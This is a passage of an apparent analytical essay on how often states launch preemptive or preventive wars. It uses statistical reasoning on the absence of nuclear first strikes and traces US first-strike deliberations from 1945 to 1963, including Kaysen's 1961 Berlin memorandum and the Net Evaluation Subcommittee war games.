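Scholars disagree about whether Reiter's three cases count as preemptive. Scott Sagan has argued that the great powers went to war in 1914 more to keep their commitments to allies than out of fear of attack. RAND also lists Germany's war on Russia as one of eight preventive wars between major powers since 1792, because German planners expected Russia's growing army and improving railways to tip the balance against them. Van Evera's lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, name Russia and France as the states that preempted in 1914, because they took early steps towards mobilisation. Even the 1967 war, the textbook case, is open to doubt. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet at the time, said in 1982 that Egypt's troop concentrations had not proved that it was about to attack.

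Other critics think Reiter counts too few preemptive wars. RAND reports that Van Evera makes this objection and adds that the few there have been were devastating and could happen again. *Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that scholars undercount because they do not like to credit dictators with genuine fear or to admit that democracies have planned to start wars. Its examples include Hitler's fear of an attack by Stalin, Polish and French thinking about a war to stop Hitler, and British talk of "Copenhagening" rival fleets, which meant seizing or sinking them in harbour, as the Royal Navy had done to Denmark's in 1807. Several of these were only ideas, so they would not add to a count of wars. The study's stronger point is that a successful first strike may destroy the proof that there was ever a threat. Historians may then code a state that preempted in time as an ordinary aggressor.

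The numbers are much larger when preventive wars are included. Lindley classed a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, reasoning that a satisfied state fights only when it feels threatened. His best estimate was that 29 percent of the 79 wars met this test, though the figure ranged from 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules. He could not separate preemption from prevention because the databases do not record how imminent each threat was. If Reiter's count of three preemptive wars is correct, about 20 of Lindley's roughly 23 wars were preventive. Betts also called preventive wars common, judging by the reasons attackers give.

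Reiter's count leaves out preventive wars, so it is useful for judging frightened states in a crisis but much less useful for judging a confident state with better sensors. The frequency of preventive war is more relevant to the confident state, and it is far less reassuring. However, in none of the wars Lindley studied did a state try to destroy another's nuclear arsenal.

Lindley also compared the two sides' power, measured by population, industry and military spending. States that started preemptive or preventive wars had less than half the combined power of the states they attacked, which he took as a sign of desperation. States that attacked to change the existing order had at least twice the power of their victims. A state that had used AI to expose its rival's forces would be strong in the respect that mattered most, so its position would be closer to that of the stronger attackers.

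Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut found in earlier work that states that started wars won 73 percent of them in the 1800s but only 33 percent after 1945. If governments start wars in the hope of winning, most that started one after 1945 misjudged something. A leader could therefore feel nearly certain of success when the real odds were much worse. This should worry both camps, because feeling certain is enough to tempt a leader, and a failed strike against a nuclear power would be catastrophic.

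### What an absence of strikes can show

No state has ever launched a disarming nuclear strike, so anyone estimating the chance of one has no past cases to count. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 60 crises in which a nuclear-armed state could have struck first. The observed rate is 0 percent, but the true rate could be higher. If leaders had a 5 percent chance of striking in each crisis, the probability of 60 crises passing without a strike would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or a little under 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 5 percent per crisis. Dividing three by the number of cases gives this ceiling approximately.

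At a rate of 5 percent per crisis, the chance of at least one strike over ten more crises would be about 40 percent. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to 1 percent would take about 300 crises without a strike.

The true rate could be far below the ceiling, even a tiny fraction of 1 percent, and 60 crises without a strike would fit that rate better than they fit the ceiling. If an analyst began by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, those 60 crises would imply about a 14 percent chance of at least one strike in the next ten. An analyst who began with more confidence in leaders' restraint would arrive at a lower figure. With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

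These calculations also assume that each crisis is a separate test, but many nuclear crises involved the same rivals, similar weapons and sometimes the same leaders. If the 60 crises fell into 12 groups, and every crisis within a group was bound to turn out the same way, the record would contain only 12 separate tests, and the ceiling would rise from 5 percent to about 22 percent.

### Which crises to count

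The rate of preemption depends even more on the reference class, the set of cases used to calculate it. Reiter's three wars are about 4 percent of the 79 major wars in the database that Lindley used. A related database contains about 2,300 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and three is only 0.13 percent of those. Neither percentage shows how leaders behave when preemption is a serious option, because most disputes never came near a major war and most wars began for reasons unrelated to fear of an imminent attack.

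A more useful class would contain only crises in which leaders believed both that an attack was coming and that striking first would help. No agreed list of such crises exists. If there had been only ten since 1815, three preemptive wars would mean that leaders struck first in 30 percent of them. Preemption could therefore be rare in history but fairly common when leaders hold both beliefs.

The nuclear record has the same weakness. Suppose that only six of the 60 imaginary crises gave a leader a good chance of a successful disarming strike. If none of the six led to a strike, the ceiling for that type of crisis would be about 39 percent. The other 54 would show that leaders do not launch attacks that are likely to fail, which hardly anyone disputes. With only three such crises, the ceiling would rise to 63 percent, and if there were no such crises, the record would set no ceiling.

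The record may contain few good opportunities for preemption because states worked to avoid them. A government that knows its forces are vulnerable can hide them, build more or keep out of quarrels. Suppose 100 disputes could grow into crises, and ten of those crises would offer one side a strike that was almost certain to succeed. If the vulnerable side backs down early in nine of those ten and the other 91 disputes become crises, only one of the crises historians find will provide much evidence of how leaders handle such an opportunity. Reiter's own explanation, that leaders use diplomacy to avoid wars they do not want, implies some selection of this kind.

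The record still has some value as a forecast despite selection. If exposed states keep backing down, nuclear war may stay rare even if leaders are no more restrained than the opportunity view supposes. But a state backs down or hides its forces only if it knows they are vulnerable. Past caution would offer a government little protection if better tracking software had exposed its forces without its knowledge.

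### Two hypotheses about restraint

The dispute can be simplified to two hypotheses. Under constant restraint, leaders strike in 1 percent of crises whatever their chance of success. Under conditional restraint, they strike in 1 percent of crises when success is doubtful and in 50 percent when it is nearly certain. These percentages are invented for illustration. Because the hypotheses differ only when success is nearly certain, the strike rate in crises where success was doubtful can't distinguish between them.

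Each hypothesis gives a probability to what happened. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds by which the evidence favours one hypothesis.

| What happened | Probability under constant restraint | Probability under conditional restraint | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 doubtful cases, no strike | 55% | 55% | Neither |
| 1 near-certain case, no strike | 99% | 50% | Constant restraint, about 2 to 1 |
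| 3 near-certain cases, no strike | 97% | 12.5% | Constant restraint, about 8 to 1 |
| 1 near-certain case, a strike | 1% | 50% | Conditional restraint, 50 to 1 |

The 60 doubtful cases do not help distinguish the two hypotheses, and neither would 600, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour in them. Even one near-certain case in which the leader held back would be evidence for constant restraint. After three such cases, someone who began by thinking the hypotheses equally likely would give constant restraint a probability of about 89 percent.

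As evidence about restraint, one strike in a near-certain case would outweigh five refusals. A strike would be very surprising if restraint were constant, whereas a refusal would be only mildly surprising if restraint were conditional. Supporters of the restraint view therefore need several good cases, and one counterexample could outweigh them all.

Real cases will also be harder to classify than these. If historians think there was only an even chance that a leader who held back believed success was nearly certain, the odds in favour of constant restraint fall from about 2 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. Three such cases together would give odds of about 2.4 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for three clear ones.

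A milder form of the opportunity view is that leaders would strike in 10 percent of near-certain cases instead of 50. Each refusal would then favour constant restraint by only 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 22 refusals to reach 8 to 1. Yet a 10 percent rate would still mean a 65 percent chance of at least one strike across ten near-certain crises. History might provide enough evidence to reject the idea that leaders usually take a good opportunity, but it is very unlikely to provide enough to reject the idea that they sometimes do.

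One objection is that cases don't divide neatly into doubtful and near-certain strikes. If willingness to strike rises gradually with the odds, a leader who held back at a 70 percent chance of success provides some evidence of restraint, though less than one who held back at 99 percent. A leader's reasons matter too. If a president rejected a doubtful strike because it might fail, his refusal doesn't show what he would do with better odds. But if he rejected it as murder and never asked about the odds, that is some evidence that he would also refuse a strike likely to succeed. Records of what advisers told leaders and how the leaders answered can therefore be better evidence than a longer list of crises in which no one struck.

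### Conventional strikes that looked likely to succeed

Leaders have faced promising opportunities to strike first with conventional weapons. RAND examined 12 cases between 1945 and 2002 in which a government considered a preemptive or preventive attack. In eight of them, the potential target was a state, and the government attacked in four of those eight. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, Egypt and Syria in 1967, and Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States attacked Grenada in 1983. None of those targets had nuclear weapons. In the other four cases, the United States held back three times, against the Soviet Union or China, and Israel held back once, in 1973. RAND did not choose the cases at random, so four out of eight is not an estimate of how often leaders strike.

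Israel's decisions in 1967 and 1973 are useful to compare because it faced much the same main enemies and fear of attack both times. Betts regards 1967 as the only preemptive war that was clearly right to fight, and calls the circumstantial evidence of Arab plans "as good as such evidence ever gets". Israel's prewar borders left it at risk of being cut apart by an Arab offensive. Its air force had a plan to destroy Egypt's aircraft on the ground, and its commanders were confident it would work. The government spent two weeks sounding out Washington, then attacked on 5 June and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force within hours.

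On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders had a warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff proposed an air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared that the United States would not help a country that had fired first. Under the fearful leader's rule, q was close to 100 percent, and Israel still waited.

Israel's decision not to strike first in 1973 is a poor example of restraint in the face of near-certain success. Egypt and Syria had strengthened their air defences since 1967, so an air strike might have blunted the attack but could not have prevented it. Israeli leaders also expected to win after absorbing the first blow, which made waiting seem an acceptable risk. Meir was worried about losing a supplier that Israel might badly need, and was not giving up an advantage out of respect for the law. Betts knew of no case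 in which a government that thought war strategically necessary held back because international law forbade it.

Israel's leaders seriously debated bombing Iran's nuclear sites around 2010 to 2012 and decided against it. In June 2025 Israel did bomb them, and the United States bombed three of the sites as well. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026. Benjamin Netanyahu was prime minister during both the earlier debate and the attacks, so a change of leader does not explain the change in behaviour.

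By June 2025 the Israeli government had good reason to think that an attack on Iran would succeed militarily and that Israel could bear the retaliation. In 2024 Israeli aircraft had damaged Iran's air defences, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets were supposed to deter such an attack, had lost many of its leaders and weapons. Iran had also fired two large salvos at Israel that year, which did little damage. When Israel attacked in 2025, Iran fired hundreds of missiles even as Israeli aircraft hunted its launchers, and killed around 30 people in Israel. After the United States bombed Iran, Iran gave notice before firing at an American base in Qatar, and nobody died. When the Israeli and American governments decided to attack again in 2026, they had already seen what Iranian retaliation could do.

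Israel struck in 1967, 2025 and 2026, when it was confident and thought it could bear the retaliation. It waited in 1973, when a strike seemed less useful and more politically damaging. This pattern fits conditional restraint, but it has other possible explanations. By 2025 Iran's nuclear programme had advanced, the Hamas attack of October 2023 had made Israelis less willing to live with threats, and Washington was more willing to take part. Choosing famous cases also favours the opportunity view, because attacks are usually better known than decisions to leave a weak enemy alone.

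Some of these attacks were preventive by the usual definition, not preemptive. Israel called its 2025 attack on Iran preemptive, but the attack's main purpose was to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. The attacks on Iran therefore do little to undermine Reiter's finding that wars rarely begin because a state fears imminent attack. They are still relevant to the dispute about exposed forces, because a state that used AI to locate a rival's arsenal might have the same preventive motive.

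An attack can also succeed militarily without achieving its purpose. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, but Betts doubted that the raid had slowed Iraq's weapons programme and thought it might have spurred the programme on. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, found that preventive attacks have generally failed to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If leaders had given that record much weight, they might have held back more often. Israel and the United States struck Iran anyway, which suggests that likely military success and tolerable retaliation can persuade leaders to attack even when the longer-term benefit is in doubt.

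None of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is the most important difference from a nuclear case. When Israel attacked Iran in 2025, it fully expected Iran to fire back, so s, the chance that a strike leaves no retaliation, was close to zero. The attack was acceptable to Israel because D, the damage from retaliation, was small. Against a nuclear power D is enormous, so the expected loss can be small only if s is very close to 1.

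Leaders may treat a certain loss of 100 lives differently from a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing ten million, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. One prime minister might accept the certain deaths as part of a war but refuse to run a small risk of national destruction, while another might refuse the certain deaths and dismiss the small risk as negligible. The strikes of 1967, 2025 and 2026 show only that leaders will accept retaliation they expect their country to survive.

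## What American leaders were told about a first strike, 1945 to 1963

The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons for most of the years from 1945 to 1963, so a disarming strike should have looked more attractive then than at any time since. Officials wrote down many of their estimates and arguments, and historians have since got a good part of these papers released. They record what presidents were told about the odds and what they asked in reply. They also include an outline of a disarming strike from the Berlin crisis of 1961.

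### The monopoly and preventive war

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, so an American attack could not have brought nuclear retaliation. If fear of such retaliation had been the only thing holding leaders back, this would have been the time to strike.

The United States had very few bombs: about nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Planners also knew little about where to drop them, and chose many targets from captured German photographs and old maps. The Harmon report, a military study of the late 1940s, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe. The Soviet Union would have retaliated with tanks against America's allies.

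NSC-68, the Truman administration's strategy review of April 1950, gave both moral and military reasons against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. It also judged that atomic bombing alone would not make Soviet leaders give in, and would leave them able to overrun most of Europe and Asia. Either reason might have been enough by itself, but American leaders did not have to test that.

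That September Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. This is better evidence for the restraint view, because an officer claimed excellent odds of success and his superiors rejected the idea on principle. But there is no sign that Truman believed Anderson's estimate, and it would have been easy for him to condemn the plan if he also thought it would fail.

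Eisenhower came closer to taking preventive war seriously. In 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force the country to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. The next year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the country consider bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. Eisenhower turned this down, and by the end of 1954 his official policy ruled out preventive war. He told senior officers that even a victory would leave a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok with no government. Better intelligence about Soviet bombers would not have answered that objection, because it concerned the value of winning.

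### Preemption stays in the plans

Neither president promised to wait for the Soviet Union to strike first. NSC-68 rejected preventive war but called for American forces to be ready to strike as soon as the Soviet Union attacked and, if possible, before its attack landed. Air Force Colonel Brian Gunderson made the same distinction in a briefing prepared in December 1958 for the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and very secret body that estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both sides. He argued that the policy against preventive war did not require the country to suffer a devastating surprise attack before launching its bombers. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published the briefing in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

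Officials therefore objected to preventive war mainly because it was aggression, and much less because it meant using nuclear weapons first. Those who found an unprovoked attack unthinkable were willing to plan a nuclear strike if warned that the enemy was about to attack. In the fearful leader's rule, C was large in peacetime and much smaller once an attack seemed imminent. The moral objections raised in the Truman and Eisenhower years are a poor guide to how a frightened president would treat an enemy whose forces were exposed in a crisis.

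American analysts expected Soviet leaders to reason the same way. In 1954, a forerunner of the subcommittee reported on an imagined Soviet attack in 1957. In this scenario, Moscow would strike mainly to preempt an American attack that it expected. Soviet bomber crews would fly one-way missions, and the bombing would kill up to 9.6 million people in industrial areas.

Estimates of the damage from a Soviet attack then rose quickly. In its 1957 report, the subcommittee estimated that a war in 1960 would kill 46 million Americans if air defences were on alert and around 85 million if they were not. Its 1958 report projected 50 million deaths in a population of 179 million. In a special study for Eisenhower in 1959, its staff warned that long-range Soviet missiles would soon make it "questionable" that the United States could prevail, meaning survive as a nation while its enemies lost the will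 and ability to fight. The staff wanted the means to destroy Soviet missiles before launch. The military's interest in striking first grew along with the fear of a Soviet attack, but the missiles behind that fear were also the hardest targets to destroy in time.

### The warning to McNamara

On 26 January 1961, less than a week after Robert McNamara became Kennedy's secretary of defense, analysts briefed him on WSEG-50, a study by the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group. According to a State Department *Editorial Note* on the briefing, they concluded that counterforce alone was not "a high confidence measure" for preventing unacceptable damage to the United States, even if the United States struck first.

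The group expected intercontinental missiles to be the most effective weapons on both sides in the mid-1960s. It thought each country should then be able to keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralise "without a major technological breakthrough". It advised McNamara to build forces that could retaliate heavily however a war began, and to meet local aggression with local forces.

WSEG-50 was a forecast, and it said little about whether a strike might succeed in 1961, when the Soviet Union still had few missiles. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but within months his staff were increasingly sure it was behind. By September American intelligence had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to cut its estimate sharply, and an estimate dated 21 September put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States.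 The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and thought there had been about 50 by the middle of the year. Either force was small enough to attack, at least on paper. The analysts expected 75 to 125 launchers by the middle of 1963, so anyone who favoured a disarming strike could see an opportunity that would be gone by then.

### Berlin and the existing war plan

A crisis over Berlin made the question of a first strike urgent. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a German peace treaty by December. The treaty would have changed the status of West Berlin. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. If Soviet forces blocked the roads to the city, Western troops might try to fight their way through, and they would probably lose.

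On 20 July Kennedy attended his first briefing by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. It described a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in late 1963 that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later recalled that Kennedy turned to him, perhaps after this meeting, and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) printed a military aide's notes on the meeting and presented them as describing an American first strike planned for 1963. The National Security Archive has good reason to reject this reading, since the subcommittee's own summary describes a Soviet surprise attack.

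Kennedy's revulsion did not stop him from asking about striking first. A week later he met the Joint Chiefs, and notes of the meeting appear in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. He said that in a conventional war in Central Europe, the most important thing was to be ready to use nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did. He asked whether the United States could make such a decision without the enemy finding out, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force described how much warning the approaching bombers would give. Kennedy's moral objection to nuclear war was therefore not absolute, at least when a war in Europe was already under way.

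The plan he had inherited was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for the 1962 fiscal year. Its 16 options had the same targets and differed only in how many weapons would be ready to launch. The full force would have carried about 3,400 weapons to 1,077 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. China would have been a target even if it had stayed out of the war. The Joint Chiefs expected 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese deaths, according to *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on Unredacted, the Archive's blog.

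### Kaysen's plan

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, thought the SIOP-62 war plan useless for Berlin. On 5 September 1961 he sent a memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen 1961), to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative. Kaysen asked whether, if Soviet troops had just thrown back three Western divisions at the East German border, killing more than half the Soviet population would be the appropriate next step, and whether the president would be ready to take it. He also argued that the attack would be so large that the Soviet Union would see it coming and fire back, most probably at cities.

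Kaysen proposed that the United States prepare to start a general war with a small first strike. It would hit only the weapons that could reach the United States, kill as few civilians as possible, and leave most American weapons in reserve. Khrushchev would know that his cities were still standing and that the reserve could destroy them. Kaysen hoped that this threat would keep Khrushchev from using whatever Soviet weapons had survived.

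Kaysen's calculation began with 88 aiming points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases from which bombers would set out for America, and 16 points at intercontinental missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could come an hour later, which left 62 points for the first wave. Kaysen assumed that 42 of these formed 21 pairs, each close enough together for one bomber to hit both points within about 20 minutes, so the first wave needed 41 bombers. All would drop their first bombs within a quarter of an hour. To allow for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way, 55 would enter Soviet airspace. They would spread out and fly low, because American intelligence believed that Soviet air defences lost most of their effectiveness below about 1,000 feet.

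Kaysen ruled out missiles, the obvious weapon for a fast attack, because the United States would have fewer than 200 over the following months and he expected them to be unreliable and inaccurate. He estimated that if bombers exploded their weapons in the air over remote bases, the first raid would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not many more than 500,000.

He claimed only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". Soviet radar might detect the bombers and give most of the Soviet force time to launch. The first wave might succeed and the second fail. There could be more missile sites than he had counted, some bombers might be airborne with bombs on board, and missile submarines could be at sea. The missile sites were the most urgent targets. He assumed there were eight at most, but American forces could target only four of them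 at the time, and the plan depended on new intelligence to target the rest.

If a quarter of the 55 bombers failed, 41 would get through, but they might not cover all 41 routes. Unless crews could swap targets in flight, the 14 extra aircraft could back up only 14 routes. Losses of one in four would then leave seven or eight routes with no bomber, and some of those routes led to two targets. SIOP-62 itself, which sent several weapons to many targets, offered on average an 87 percent chance that at least one would explode on its target.

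Missing a base would not always have led to retaliation, because Soviet forces were slow to launch. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported to Kennedy later that month that Soviet missiles on routine standby took up to three hours to launch, so follow-on raids might have caught many of them. If the crews were on alert and the missiles fuelled, the time fell to between five and ten minutes, less than the 15-minute spread of Kaysen's first wave. The strike would have had its best chance in a quiet month, but nobody was proposing it for one. Kaysen had designed the raid for the aftermath of a lost battle in Germany, when Soviet crews would very likely have been on alert.

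### How many Americans might die

In an annex, Kaysen tried to estimate the damage if an American first strike partly failed. He put the full Soviet long-range force at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, a megaton being the explosive power of a million tons of TNT. In his sample calculation the total was 1,644 megatons, and bombers carried more than three-quarters of it. The share that might survive the strike and reach its targets ranged from none to nearly all.

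If only a few megatons landed on American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, or 3 to 7 percent of the population. New York and Chicago were so densely populated that a handful of large weapons could virtually wipe them out. "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill," he wrote. He assumed that each intercontinental missile carried seven megatons and each heavy bomber four, so a single missile that survived an American first strike could have killed millions of Americans.

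Kaysen suggested in response that by the time a president considered the raid, the only alternative might be SIOP-62, for which planners expected at least 16 million American casualties. Even a raid that partly failed could then look like the humane option. His case assumes that general war is coming anyway. A president who could still settle over Berlin would compare the raid with peace, and would have to count 5 million deaths as a catastrophe he had caused.

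The fearful leader's rule can be applied to the same figures. The subcommittee had told Kennedy that a Soviet surprise attack would kill 48 to 71 million Americans. If an American raid was sure to end with a few megatons on American cities, 5 to 13 million Americans would die. If only American deaths counted, striking first would look better than waiting once the chance of a Soviet attack passed somewhere between 7 and 27 percent. The chance could rise that high in a serious crisis. These thresholds are also optimistic about striking first, since they ignore the chance of a much worse failure, every death outside the United States, and the briefing's assumption that the Soviet attack would come two years later.

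The plan would have protected Europe even less. The Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at America's allies. Kaysen suggested leaving these for follow-on attacks by fighters and carrier aircraft, or deterring their use by threatening Soviet cities. Even a perfect first wave would have left most of them untouched. It would have been a counterforce strike meant to limit damage, but it could not have disarmed the Soviet Union.

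Kaysen later said in an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that "we weren't very confident". He insisted that he and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who worked on the idea with him, had wanted to see what such a plan would look like and had never thought carrying it out was a good idea. The memorandum is less detached, calling for the country to be ready to start a general war and listing the raid's advantages over SIOP-62. But its formal request was for a study, and its author described his figures as "crude and sketchy".

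### Kennedy's questions and the generals' answers

Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of the memorandum on 19 September. The same day, with the president's agreement, he sent on a list of questions for General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, the force of bombers and land-based missiles. Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* listed among the alleged weaknesses of SIOP-62 that the United States could not carry out a surprise first strike "exclusively against Soviet military targets". The questions were practical:

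- Could planners leave whole areas out of the attack, and at what risk?
- If a strike left many medium-range missiles facing Europe, would adding them to the first wave make it too big to achieve surprise?
- Could the president stop the attack if the enemy surrendered?
- What would happen if the bombers took off on a false alarm?

Kaysen raised the last question. He had calculated that bombers recalled after six hours in the air would need about eight hours before they could take off again. Commanders who knew they would be weak during those hours might refuse to accept that an alarm was false. This resembles Schelling's problem with warning systems, but here the fear of looking vulnerable after a mistake makes the mistake harder to admit.

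Taylor's staff probably drafted the list, so it is better evidence of what Kennedy was willing to ask than of what he was thinking. None of the questions is about whether a first strike would be wrong. A government that had already ruled out a first strike would have had little reason to worry about tactical surprise.

At a meeting with Kennedy on 20 September, Power complained that the United States had usable photographs of only 10 percent of the Soviet Union. He argued that since these showed 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles, there might be many times more in the rest of the country. Lemnitzer and Taylor disputed both the figure and the conclusion. Power wanted to resume U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. He thought the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and in the coming year, and he advised that if general atomic war was inevitable, the United States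 should strike first. The note-taker added, "presumably after locating the essential Soviet nuclear targets".

Kennedy did not comment on this advice, according to the historian William Burr's guide to the Berlin papers, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001). He asked instead how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles. The meeting notes record no discussion of Kaysen's alternative.

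The next day's intelligence estimate contradicted Power about the number of missiles but gave some support to his worry about hidden ones. Analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where intercontinental missiles were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, including two, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, in places where nobody had suspected them. The analysts were right that the force was small, but a disarming strike also requires knowing the location of every weapon, and these two discoveries showed that earlier suspicions were a poor guide to where the missiles were.

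Lemnitzer replied on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence", and he had little patience with its critics. He argued that more flexible plans would be possible once American forces were better able to survive an attack, because weapons that might not survive had to be used quickly. The American military thus felt some use-it-or-lose-it pressure even though it was far ahead of the Soviet Union. Lemnitzer did not object to striking first. In effect, the Joint Chiefs rejected Kaysen's proposal for a small first strike and kept their existing plan for a large one. Burr explains that preemptive options were already part of American planning for a major war with the Soviet Union.

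By then the crisis was easing. Kennedy and Khrushchev were writing to each other privately, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, hinted in a speech Kennedy had approved that Washington knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. The administration used its advantage without attacking, by letting the Soviet Union know that it was exposed.

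Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy considered a first strike during the Berlin crisis. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that the administration had "strongly considered" one. Burr says that Kennedy and key officials "briefly considered" a limited one. The papers fit Burr's wording better. They contain a staff memorandum, a summary, a list of questions and a reply that does not address the proposal, but no order to prepare the raid. Kaysen did recall that, after the memorandum, McNamara asked his planners for a more careful version of the calculation.

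### From superiority to stalemate

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee did not study an American first strike in detail until its report of August 1962. The report described a hypothetical war in 1965 that began with a North Vietnamese invasion of South Vietnam and Laos and grew into a general war with China and the Soviet Union. The subcommittee's staff played the war twice, with the Soviet Union preempting in one version and the United States in the other. Both versions opened with strikes on nuclear forces, ended with massive attacks on cities, and killed millions on both sides. In both, the subcommittee found that the "net balance" would favour the United States.

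This claim was about relative strength, which helps explain why superiority did not tempt leaders to attack. The side that came out ahead would still have lost many of its cities. Kaysen had mocked the underlying idea the year before, pointing out that by its logic a country that lost 30 percent of its people had won if its enemy lost 60 percent.

Two months after the report, in October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Fear of attack was as high as at any time in the Cold War. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, which had a few hundred that could reach America. Kennedy had been briefed on the new war plan, SIOP-63, on 14 September, as another State Department *Editorial Note* records. But the first strike he and his advisers debated was a conventional air attack on the missiles in Cuba, a small area close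 to American airfields and under constant watch. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the attack, described hundreds of sorties on the first day. He admitted that he could not guarantee to destroy every missile, according to McNamara's notes of the meeting, described in the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War documents. The Americans also did not know that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Since the Air Force could not promise to destroy a few dozen missiles 90 miles from Florida, nobody could have promised him that a first strike would destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. The United States held back despite its fear and its much greater strength, but it also had reason to doubt that a strike would succeed.

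The estimates were bleaker a year later. For its 1963 study, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee simulated two wars for each year from 1964 to 1968, one with each side striking first. It assumed that both sides had been on high alert for days. Its *Oral Report* (1963) gives the results for 1964 and for a special case in 1968 in which the United States had many more missiles and much better defences.

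| War | Weapons hitting the United States | Megatons | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Soviet Union strikes first | 409 | 2,584 | 93 million |
| 1964, United States strikes first | 108 | 662 | 63 million |
| 1968 special case, United States strikes first | 106 | 950 | 51 million |

In the subcommittee's 1964 scenarios, striking first removed about three-quarters of the weapons that would have hit the United States but prevented only about a third of the American deaths. The first weapons to land on large cities do most of the killing, and the subcommittee assumed that Soviet commanders would aim everything they had left at cities. A president certain that war was coming could save 30 million American lives by striking first. By the rule given earlier, a president who was unsure would have to put the chance of war above 68 percent (63 divided by 93) before striking first reduced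 expected American deaths. This threshold leaves out Soviet deaths, which were about 140 million whichever side began the war.

The special case comes closest to the conditions that AI tracking might create. The planners assumed that the United States had enough missiles to destroy all but 1 or 2 percent of the Soviet missiles whose locations it knew. They also assumed that only 5 percent of bomber weapons would get through, and that the United States had missile defences around 23 cities and blast shelters for 34 million people. They estimated that 51 million Americans would still die, killed by weapons from submarines, aircraft, the few known missiles that survived, and missiles the United States had not located well enough to attack. Destroying nearly all the known targets was not enough because much of the damage came from hidden weapons.

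Some of the assumptions favoured the attacker. Neither side fired on warning of an attack, only after a weapon had exploded on its own soil. Others put the attacker at a disadvantage. Soviet commanders never held back to save their remaining cities, as Kaysen had hoped they would. If Kaysen was right, a first strike could have caused far fewer deaths, but a president would have had to risk losing New York if Khrushchev did not show restraint minutes after the United States bombed his country.

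General Leon Johnson, who directed the subcommittee's staff, presented the results to the National Security Council on 12 September 1963. According to the National Security Archive's account of the meeting, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage. Johnson said that nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments. Rusk disagreed, arguing that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other past what it would tolerate. The war plans continued to include an option to preempt if there was reliable warning.

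### How good the chances were

None of these strikes was nearly certain to disarm the Soviet Union. During the American nuclear monopoly there was no Soviet nuclear force to destroy, but the United States could not win the war it would have started. The raid planned in 1961 had a "fair" chance of partial success, left out submarines and most of the missiles facing Europe, and relied on finding four more missile sites. By 1963, in the government's own war games, tens of millions of Americans died after an American first strike. Success was doubtful in all these cases, so leaders would have held back under either hypothesis about restraint.

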